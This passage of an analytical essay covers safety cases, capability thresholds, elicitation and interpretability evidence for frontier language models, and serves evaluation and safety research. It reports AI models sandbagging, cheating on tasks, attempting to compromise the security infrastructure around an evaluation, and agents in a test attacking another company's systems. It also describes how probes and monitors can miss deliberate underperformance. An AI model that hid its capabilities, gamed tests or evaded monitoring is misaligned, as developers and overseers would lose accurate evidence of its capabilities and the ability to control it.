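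One result passed the test. In Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along the cue direction with its value under the other cue. The effect was 0.00047, reliably larger than either control produced. But the edits were unequal. Every direction had a length of one, yet the size of a replacement also depends on how much the two runs differ along that direction:

size of edit = |[h(donor) − h(base)]·v|

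where v is the direction. The edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled one, and about twelve times as large as the edit along the random one. A larger edit may have a larger effect whatever the direction means.

The design also has a confound that equal edits would not remove. Because the explained answer is always X, changing the cue from X to another option changes both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer. The model might respond only to whether the expert agreed.

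Eftekharizadeh rightly concludes from the failed tests only that this dependence is "not established". The explanation might still depend on the cue through a different subspace, a non-linear code or other components. His effects are far smaller than those of Steele and colleagues, whose routers changed the answer every time. A scrambled control probably would not reproduce all of that pattern. But most of their comparisons were with random subspaces, the kind of control that did not reveal the problem in Llama-3.2-3B. They could train a subspace on pairs with scrambled target colours and check how well it controls the answers.

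### Why steering does not identify a representation

Steering, which means pushing activations in a chosen direction, can reliably change a model's behaviour without showing what the direction represents. Suppose steering makes a model answer more false-belief questions correctly. The direction may strengthen the model's tracking of belief, or it may instead make the model favour the first place mentioned or avoid the object's real location. Any of these would raise the score on a test made up only of false-belief stories.

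Zhu and colleagues used probes to read beliefs from Mistral. Prakash and colleagues note that Zhu's team also intervened on the belief states and substantially changed performance, which is evidence that those activations can influence the answers. To show that the activations carry a particular character's belief, a researcher would also need to show that altering only that belief changes the answer about that character as predicted, while answers about other characters and the real object stay the same.

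Side effects are easy to miss if the researcher measures only the behaviour she wants. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, describes a small model that tracks two hidden processes. Steering the model could improve control of the intended state while changing a state that was supposed to stay fixed.

An intervention can even create a connection that the model does not normally use. Eftekharizadeh cites work by Makelov and colleagues on this problem. Suppose direction a registers Anna's belief but no later layer reads it, while direction b affects the answer but is constant in ordinary runs. A researcher swaps activations along a mixture of the two,

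v = (a + b)/√2

where a and b have length one and are at right angles. If the donor differs from the base by 2 units along a and by nothing along b, the swap adds

(2a·v)v = a + b

It moves the activations by one unit along b, which changes the answer. In ordinary runs, Anna's belief never reached b.

A useful check on this is to remove the direction during an ordinary run, as Steele and colleagues did with the routers. This shows that the model's normal answers depend on something in that subspace. In the example, though, removing v could also disturb b, so the check is not decisive. It helps that removing a router made the model give the competing colour from the story. General damage would more likely have produced varied errors.

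### What a researcher can claim

A well-controlled intervention supports a causal claim about a particular model, place in the network and set of inputs. Steele and colleagues' results support the claim that Qwen2.5-14B has a subspace at the end of the question that influences whether the model reports the colour a character believes an object to be or its real colour. This claim covers short stories about colours from a few templates, with worked examples in the prompt. The swaps provide considerable evidence for it, but the available controls provide less than one would like. The results do not yet show that the model has a separate store for each character's beliefs.

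Prakash and colleagues studied larger models, but their results cover only stories that the models answered correctly. When a model fails, it may be using the same mechanism badly or using a different one, and an experiment limited to successes cannot show which. A claim about one model also does not carry over to another with the same test score, since networks can reach similar scores through different internal mechanisms.

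These experiments require access to the activations, which outside researchers usually lack for commercial models. Steele and colleagues could test GPT-4o's answers but had to use open models for their interventions. GPT-4o's perfect score on their stories is therefore no evidence that it uses the same slot and routers as the open models.

To extend the claim to new inputs, the researcher should test the same subspace on a different kind of story. For example, she could take the subspace she found with the cup story and use it in the one where Ravi phones Olga about the vase. If the swap switches the model's answer between the colour Olga believes the vase to be and its real colour, as predicted, the model probably uses the same internal state in both stories. If the swap works only after she searches for a new subspace, she has evidence about the second story but much less reason to think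 that the model handles both in the same way.

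## How do safety cases use capability tests?

Before releasing a language model, a developer may have to decide whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Leading developers have set capability thresholds, levels at which they require further safeguards, and they use tests to judge whether a model has reached each one. Like the evaluator with her cup stories, they use performance on chosen items to infer ability over a wider range of tasks. But they rely on a model's failures to place it below a threshold, and those failures are weak evidence of inability until the tester has dealt with poor prompts, awkward answer formats and similar obstacles.

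Marie Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as an argument, set out in steps and backed by evidence, that releasing a system in a particular way would be safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes their definition. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, railways and medical systems have since adopted them.

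The simplest safety case for a language model is that it can't do the harmful thing even without safeguards (an inability argument). If that is false or doubtful, the developer can instead argue that safeguards would stop the system (a control argument), or that the system could do harm but reliably won't (a trustworthiness argument). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks step by step. According to the paper, developers at the time relied largely on inability arguments, often without stating them.

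### From a claim about risk down to a test score

The template replaces a broad claim about risk with narrower claims, level by level, until a test result can directly support one of them. Each replacement relies on an assumption, which the template includes as a separate claim. The table shows a simplified version of the part that depends on capability tests.

| Claim | What replaces it | Assumption needed |
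|---|---|---|
| The system poses no unacceptable risk through known kinds of cyberattack | It cannot enable any scenario on a list, such as giving a non-expert an apprentice's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | The scenarios cover the threat |
| It cannot give a non-expert that skill | It cannot bring a non-expert up to an apprentice's score on two sets of test tasks | The tasks and the pass mark predict real use |
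| It cannot bring a non-expert up to that score | It did not do so when the developer tested it | The test setups were suitable and elicitation was adequate |

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to get a model to show what it can do.

The first assumption is that the tests cover enough scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. Nobody can test every combination, so Goemans and colleagues have the developer test at least the easiest ones, meaning those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to help with anything harder. This seems sound if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models, but that isn't always the case. GPT-3.5 solved the standard story about the mislabelled bag but failed when the bag was transparent, a change that would give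 most people little trouble. A model might also fail at an easy attack that needs patience and succeed at a difficult one that resembles its training data. Governments also keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may need their help to list the scenarios.

The tests also leave out new kinds of attack, because nobody can write tasks for an attack that nobody has thought of. For these, the template relies on monitoring how people use the system, a procedure for revising the safety case, and another for taking the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues name two ways this could fail. Harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot recall them.

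Construct validity matters most in the step from scenarios to tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver uses hacking skills to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. There are two sets of challenges, one for discovering flaws and one for exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the developer has to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only a search engine. Experiments are the best way to find out, although volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. Where there are no experiments, experts estimate the scores. Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer eager to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on.

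Shortcuts and contamination can make success on a contrast misleading, but they are less of a concern for an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Both raise scores, so they would usually lead a developer to overestimate the danger. The greater threat to the argument is anything that lowers a capable model's score, such as a confusing interface, a missing tool or a time limit that no attacker would face.

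The template therefore devotes a whole branch to elicitation. For scenarios with skilled attackers, testers should improve the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build software that lets it work through many steps, and train it further on similar tasks. They should keep doing this on a separate set of development tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement. Less effort may be enough for a scenario about novices. Testers also need to choose a setup. An uplift experiment, in which people try to complete a task with the model's help, directly measures how much a novice gains. But a technically skilled attacker could do more by building an automated agent than by conversing with the model, so the developer may have to test agents as well.

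Even thorough testers may not match the best attackers. For example, a state could train the model on a collection of software flaws that the developer has never seen. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough that a moderate improvement after release would still leave the model short of a dangerous level.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that existing models could do this, and they proposed further training on successful solutions as the main check. Such training tends to bring out a hidden ability, but may not work if the example solutions are poor or do not suit the way the model would solve the task. By September 2026 Anthropic was checking for sandbagging as part of its release process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations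 of one model with different safeguards, reports that monitoring found no sandbagging. It also describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which makes this finding somewhat less reassuring.

### How much a failed test proves

All these assumptions affect the probability that a capable model would have failed the test anyway. By Bayes's rule, a failure multiplies the odds of capability by this probability divided by the probability that an incapable model would fail. Suppose a developer starts with even odds and that an incapable model would certainly fail. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the odds of capability to 1 to 20, a probability just under 5%. If weak prompting or badly chosen tasks would make a capable model fail 60% of the time, the same result lowers the odds only to 0.6 to 1,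 a probability of 37.5%. Even with perfect elicitation, a run of failures does not prove that a model lacks the capability, because zero successes support only an upper bound on the success rate (see the section on statistical corrections).

The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities instead. The effect could be large. Suppose a safety case assumes that the scenarios are complete, the tasks are adequate, the pass mark is right, the setups are suitable and elicitation was sufficient. If each assumption has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The remaining 23% is the probability that at least one assumption is false, not the probability that the system is dangerous, since a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails.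 Raising the probability of each assumption to 99% would reduce the 23% to about 5%.

### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at a centre for safe AI systems at the University of York and know safety cases from older industries. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the name and diagrams of safety cases but little of the method. The usual reason for writing safety cases for AI is that they have worked for aircraft and reactors, but that reason doesn't hold if researchers leave out the methods that made them work.

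Feakins and colleagues object, among other things, that the template links its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly to evidence, with no argument to explain how the evidence supports it. Monitoring and an emergency procedure are evidence that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and respond, but they reveal little about whether the system could carry one out. Writing out the argument would have shown that the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the diagram.

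Feakins and colleagues make the broader complaint that these safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. They compare them with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and passing tests without crashing is only part of the case. A safety case that begins after training cannot draw on such decisions. Goemans and colleagues deliberately limited their template to deployment and acknowledged that earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model at all, also need assurance.

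Events in 2026 have strengthened this objection. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation attacked the systems of the software company Hugging Face, so the harm came from testing rather than a released product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) now treats unauthorised action by the model as a danger during internal development as well as after release, and describes a two-week pause in certain training runs while the company strengthened its controls. A safety case written for release would come too late to address the danger during development.

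Development decisions can also directly support an inability argument. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and thinks this is partly why it cannot string together exploits as Claude Mythos 5 can. A low cyber score is more convincing evidence of inability when a known training decision helps explain it, because poor elicitation is then a less likely explanation. This is still not proof, since a model can acquire cyber skills from general training in programming.

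Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They accept that the researchers they criticise do not intend this. But the risk exists whenever a developer writes the safety case for its own product, using tasks it selected and a pass mark it set, so the template's call for independent review is important.

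### Anthropic's decisions on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities (*System Card*, September 2026).

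The CB-1 decision needs little evidence, because Anthropic can treat the model as past the threshold and apply the safeguards without proving that the model would help a novice. If the model is actually below the threshold, the result is some unnecessary restriction. Only the CB-2 decision requires an inability argument.

That argument mainly compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across Anthropic's tests, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The conclusion about Opus 5.5 can therefore be no stronger than the one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". A few months before that, Anthropic had called its decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced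 attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also begins its risk assessment with a comparison, stating that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5.

Arguing by comparison is reasonable when two models are close and the first judgement was sound. But small differences can add up along a chain of models, and an error in the first judgement carries over to all the later judgements. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report, so readers comparing decisions from different months have to check that they use the same threshold.

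Behavioural tests supplied the observations for these decisions. The chapter on chemical and biological risks in the Mythos 5.1 card is divided into human-run evaluations and automated ones, such as designing RNA sequences. But no score is enough by itself to establish whether a model can replace a rare expert. The CB-2 decision seems to have rested mainly on expert judgement that certain failures were disqualifying. The card also includes analyses of the model's internals, but these are in the alignment chapter, under the reliability of the alignment assessment.

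The decision about AI research and development is similar. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 to be at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 and far from able to substitute for its scientists and engineers. It saw no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Thezvi complained that, in the equivalent decision for Opus 5, the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and Anthropic was "going on vibes". Models score near the maximum on a saturated test, so it can no longer show whether a model is below a threshold. Thezvi is right that much of the decision depends on judgement, but "vibes" is too harsh, because that judgement also draws on specific shortcomings and measures of the pace of work.

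METR (2026), an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, also tested Opus 5.5 on this question. Under an unpaid agreement, it had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks for its capability tests. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own, which is useful corroboration. However, METR states that it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

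In one case Anthropic chose to avoid the inability argument. After releasing Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, to the standard required above its threshold for AI research, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" (it repeats the commitment in the report on Opus 4.6). In the August report, the resulting argument about misalignment starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then adds claims about how the models tend to behave and about the measures that would limit any harm. Anthropic lists among the limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise evaluations more often, than it believes. If the first claim fails, the others can still support the conclusion, whereas a pure inability argument would have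 no other support.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's latest threshold decision went the other way. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

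On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out this level for its coming model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The first evidence was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. Solutions to known flaws may be in the training data, so OpenAI built a newer version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this version, Astra gained control of the target program far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

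Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. In the browser, opening a single file let the attack escape the browser's protections and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This evidence is much closer to the threshold than a test score usually is. In the framework by Salaudeen and colleagues, a working exploit for an unknown flaw is a criterion, which OpenAI can observe directly without a theory of an underlying construct. Memorisation cannot explain an exploit for a flaw that nobody had published. OpenAI still had to generalise, because the threshold requires success in "many" systems at all levels of severity, while the announcement describes a browser, an operating system and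 the V8 tests. OpenAI nevertheless appears to have based its decision mainly on the expert-led demonstrations, with the benchmarks as supporting evidence.

The announcement includes evidence about model internals only as part of the safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect cyber abuse. These classifiers help identify misuse of a capability and were not part of the argument that Astra has that capability.

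OpenAI's decision also shows that it is much easier to establish a capability than to rule one out. A few working attacks on well-protected systems are strong evidence that a model can produce such attacks, even if the rest of the testing was poor. If Astra had found no working attacks, OpenAI would have needed every assumption in the inability template to hold before it could place the model below the threshold.

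### Tests for the ability to scheme

An inability argument can also concern what a model might do on its own initiative. Mikita Balesni and colleagues proposed safety cases for scheming. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A developer could argue that the model is unable to scheme, or unable to cause serious harm by scheming. If neither argument is credible, the developer can argue that its controls would work even if the model tried to defeat them.

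In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published sixteen tests for use in an inability argument. Five test stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven test situational awareness, the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings in pursuit of a goal. The researchers regard both abilities as prerequisites for scheming that causes severe harm, so a model that fails the tests would be very unlikely to succeed at such scheming in use. None of the leading models of the time showed a concerning level of either ability. Those models are now well out of date, so the result does not support an inability argument for the models of late 2026.

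The argument depends on the claim that successful scheming requires these two abilities, which is based on expert reasoning about how a model would have to scheme. The tests are behavioural. They are more exposed to sandbagging than tests of hacking, because a model that had both abilities would be better able to recognise the test and deliberately fail it.

| Decision | Behavioural tests | Expert judgement | Evidence about internals |
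|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 | Human-run and automated tests, compared with Mythos 5.1 | Which weaknesses are disqualifying; carried the decision | Not among the stated reasons |
| Astra is at the Critical cyber level | Exploit benchmarks, with newer flaws to avoid contamination | Expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system; carried the decision | Used in safeguards |
| Models of 2025 lacked the prerequisites for scheming | Tests of stealth and situational awareness; carried the decision | Why scheming would require these abilities | Not part of the argument |

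### Two checks on the step from score to capability

Few studies have directly measured how much a model helps people do dangerous laboratory work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of mid-2025 models with 153 novices. Of the participants with access to a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without access.

These percentages correspond to four completions among 77 people and five among 76. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points lower with a model to 6 points higher. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, such as half of all novices succeeding, but poor evidence against a smaller one, such as an increase from 6.6% to 12%, which is within the interval.

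The trial tests the assumption that a score predicts real use. Answering a question about a laboratory procedure differs from helping a beginner carry it out, so a developer who relied only on question-answering tests might overestimate what novices would gain. The trial does not show that Anthropic is wrong to treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, because the models tested were about a year older than Opus 5.5, the interval around the result is wide, and Anthropic's decision is a precaution. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so how much novices would gain from current models is unknown.

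METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem, which is how to turn a model's behaviour into a score. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The difference comes from the definition of success, so correcting for sampling error would not remove it.

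It isn't clear whether to count a cheating run as a failure, which lowers the estimate of the model's capability, or as a success, which raises it. A model that cheats to raise its score may not be trying to do the task, in which case Harding and Sharadin's method would discard the run and count successes among the rest. That works well if cheating is rare, but if a model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks, the remaining runs come disproportionately from easier ones and the estimate will be too high.

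The right scoring also depends on the threshold. A run in which a model tampered with the scoring is no evidence that it can do long research projects, but if the threshold concerns attacks on computer systems, breaking into the scoring system may be the ability that the developer should worry about. OpenAI tested for such behaviour using the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Counting those runs as failures would be a serious mistake in an argument that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks.

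### What the European code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, turns several of these assumptions into commitments. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic lists it among the rules its compliance framework covers.

Signatories to the code commit to evaluating models that may pose systemic risks with high scientific and technical rigour, which the code divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. It has external validity if it can be used to predict the model's behaviour outside the test.

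The code sets separate requirements for elicitation. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and that reduce the risks of weak elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. Their effort must at least match what relevant attackers could realistically do, and the tools they give the model must match those it will have in use. The cyber template sets a similar standard, in which the effort required also depends on the attacker.

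The code does not say how strongly a score must predict real use before a developer may rely on it, so developers must judge this case by case. Anthropic made such a judgment for Mythos 5.1 about a test of how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. A version of the model with reduced safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people, so Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive about whether the model had reached the threshold.

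## When does a threshold decision need evidence about a model's internals?

A model crosses a capability threshold if it can do the dangerous task, regardless of how it does it. A developer who has seen a model reliably do the task under realistic conditions therefore needs no evidence about its internals. Even Block's lookup table would be dangerous if its stored conversations included working attacks on current computer systems.

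Most tests use a proxy for the dangerous task, so what a success shows depends on how closely the two are related. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe a test in which a model has to exploit a flaw in the code it is given to obtain hidden information. If the task was in the training data, the model may repeat a solution from memory. Even if it wasn't, the model may find a description of the flaw online. Cutting off the internet prevents that but makes the test less realistic, because attackers have internet access.

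Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can discover new flaws. Models with this ability pass the proxy 70% of the time, and models without it pass 20% of the time, from memory. A pass raises the probability to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.16), or about 47%. Evidence about internals might help show whether the model recalled the solution, but a test on newly disclosed flaws, like the one OpenAI built for Astra, is usually simpler and more convincing.

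### What a failure leaves open

A model that fails may lack the capability, or the testers may not have brought it out. If models without the capability always fail, Bayes's rule gives

P(capable | failure) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

where p is the probability of the capability before the test and s is the probability that a capable model passes. With p at 20% and s at 70%, a failure leaves a probability of 0.06/0.86, or about 7%. If poor elicitation lowers s to 30%, the same failure leaves 0.14/0.94, or about 15%. To get down to 1%, the developer needs a test that capable models pass about 96% of the time.

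Repeating the test helps only if the failures have separate causes. With s at 30%, three independent failures leave a probability of about 8%. But if all three tests lack the same necessary tool, a capable model that fails the first will also fail the other two, and the probability stays near 15%.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that success establishes a lower bound on capability but failure can't establish an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation was the best possible. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one kind of flaw in a cybersecurity benchmark, but 71% at the first attempt when other testers gave it better supporting software. Barnett and Thiergart also say that a failure alone is not strong evidence of inability. That depends on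 how often capable models pass (s). A failure is quite strong evidence if s is 96%, but testers rarely know s.

### One model with two harnesses

A low s can come from the test software alone. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Testers run a model on these games through a harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

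The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two best scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but this does not explain the difference, because the Provider Adapter's score was at least 35 points higher at every setting. With reasoning effort set to "none", it was still 96.7%.

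OpenAI had found a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages from long games, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

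The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers under equal conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison mixed the two harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. For a capability threshold, the developer wants to know what somebody could get the model to do, so the higher score matters more. ARC-AGI-3 does not test a dangerous capability, but if it did and the threshold were a score of 80%, a developer who used only the Standard harness would wrongly place Astra below it.

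OpenAI's researchers found the problem behind GPT-5.6 Sol's low score by reading its attempts and examining the harness, without needing to look at the model's internals. But they investigated because the score puzzled them, given that the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished much longer games. Testers of a dangerous capability may have no such successes to give them reason to doubt a low score.

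### Hiding a capability and trying to recover it

To estimate s, researchers can hide a known capability in a model and see which methods recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password.

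On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, training on a single good example often recovered most of the locked capability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of task could also unlock others, even those locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of showing the model examples, often worked too but was less dependable. These models were small by current standards. More recently, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that reinforcement learning could fail to recover a capability that a model had learned to withhold, while training on demonstrations recovered it quickly.

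In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem more realistic by having one team hide capabilities from another. The first team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the second team had to identify those two. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly when it could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, and only two when it could also train the models.

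Training did recover the hidden performance very well, though. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough for both sandbagging models. The team ran out of time to try this on one of them, but Taylor and colleagues confirmed it afterwards. However, some honest models also improved. One gained ten percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. Several learned to win nearly every game of tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

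An improvement after training may therefore mean that the model was hiding an ability, that it had an ability ordinary prompts did not bring out, or that it learned something new during training. One of the sandbagging models gained about 35 points after training on the task where it underperformed, although the password raised its score by only 13. Testers need to tell these cases apart if the threshold concerns what the model can do now, but not if it concerns what an attacker with the model's weights could do, because the attacker could train the model in the same way.

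*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, by Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), tests whether evidence about internals can improve elicitation. The researchers grouped attention heads whose activations varied together, then looked for the heads that lost the most connections to their own group when the model underperformed. When they told Mistral-24B to underperform on a general-knowledge test, it scored about 24%. Switching off the selected heads raised its score to 53%, whereas switching off the same number of random heads left it at about 22%.

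They also tried four models with trained-in locks. Two had an ordinary password lock, and in the other two, training had also changed the internal activations to make the lock harder to break. "Instruct" versions of the model were trained to follow instructions, and "base" versions were not.

| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Stronger lock, base | Stronger lock, instruct |
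|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the opening words of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Put five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Train all the weights on correct answers | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Train only adjustments to the selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, ordinary training recovered much less of the hidden performance than the method guided by internals. But putting five examples in the prompt worked about as well as the guided method, so the testers did not need the activations on these models. The guided method did best on the last model, though its results there varied considerably between runs. It also depended on a behavioural method, writing the opening words of the model's answer, which already recovered part of the hidden performance. Niyigaba and colleagues chose the heads by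 comparing runs in which they had done this with the locked model's ordinary runs.

The table also shows the risk of relying on one method. A tester who used only worked examples would have found most of what anyone recovered from the first model, but less than half of what was recoverable from the third. Testers should therefore try several kinds of elicitation before treating a failure as evidence of inability.

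All these results concern capabilities that researchers hid on purpose. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be harder to elicit capabilities from a model that sandbags because of its own goals than from a password-locked one. People may also be unable to provide good demonstrations of a task that a model does better than they do. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that discovers a kind of security flaw nobody knows about, so nobody could write a training example of it. Even for human-level tasks, testers may use the wrong kind of example. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that solves physics problems best by writing simulations. If testers train it only on exact mathematical solutions, it will use simulations less and they may underestimate its ability.

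### Is behavioural evidence enough?

One view is that behavioural evidence is enough for threshold decisions. Gekker and colleagues' criteria for a good threshold support this view, though they do not argue for it outright. They say that a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and correspond closely to the threat, and that experts who see the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it. A working attack on a realistic copy of a power company's network meets all three. A pattern of activations is harder to connect to the threat, and experts may disagree about what it means.

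This view is strongest for misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers only have to be better than attackers at bringing out a capability, because attackers can't use a capability they can't bring out. Developers have advantages over most attackers because they can test a version without safety training and train the model for the dangerous task. These advantages shrink if someone steals the weights or the attacker is a state with its own experts.

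The view is weaker for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. The model could use abilities that its testers never found, so it is no longer enough for testers to elicit abilities better than human attackers can. Sandbagging is also a greater concern here.

Others hold that claims about untested conditions need mechanistic support, meaning evidence about how the model produces its behaviour. A developer who extends a test result to tasks from a different source needs some reason to expect the model to behave the same way, and knowledge of the mechanism could provide one. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which can't process audio. Anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude this without testing it. The conclusion covers every recording and every way of prompting the model, and no set of failed tests could establish that.

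Balesni and colleagues also describe a case in which behavioural evidence is not enough. A developer can argue that a model is not sandbagging by showing that it cannot sandbag, that monitoring would reveal sandbagging, or that the testers took effective steps to prevent it. Monitoring the model's written output helps little if the model can plan to underperform entirely within its activations. In 2024 they thought that the methods then available could not show such monitoring to be reliable for a model of that kind, and they described their proposal to use probes for hidden planning as speculative.

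However, the argument about GPT-2 does not carry over easily to skills such as hacking. GPT-2 has no way of taking in sound, whereas a model that can write programs already has much of what hacking requires. To rule out hacking from the model's internals, a researcher would have to show that no combination of its mechanisms can produce an attack. Finding the mechanism behind one way of doing a task does not rule out other ways, and a mechanism found on some inputs may work differently on others. Always requiring mechanistic support therefore seems too strong. The developer needs a reason to generalise, but varied tests or knowledge of the training data can also provide one.

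The third view is that mechanistic evidence is useful but too immature to base a threshold decision on. The auditing game provides some of the best evidence for this view. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores on one of the two sandbagging models across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. But the team looking for sandbagging did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. The probes also reacted to harmless habits that the opposing team had trained into some models, such as double negatives. On the second sandbagging model, the probes gave no higher scores when the model underperformed than when the password was present.

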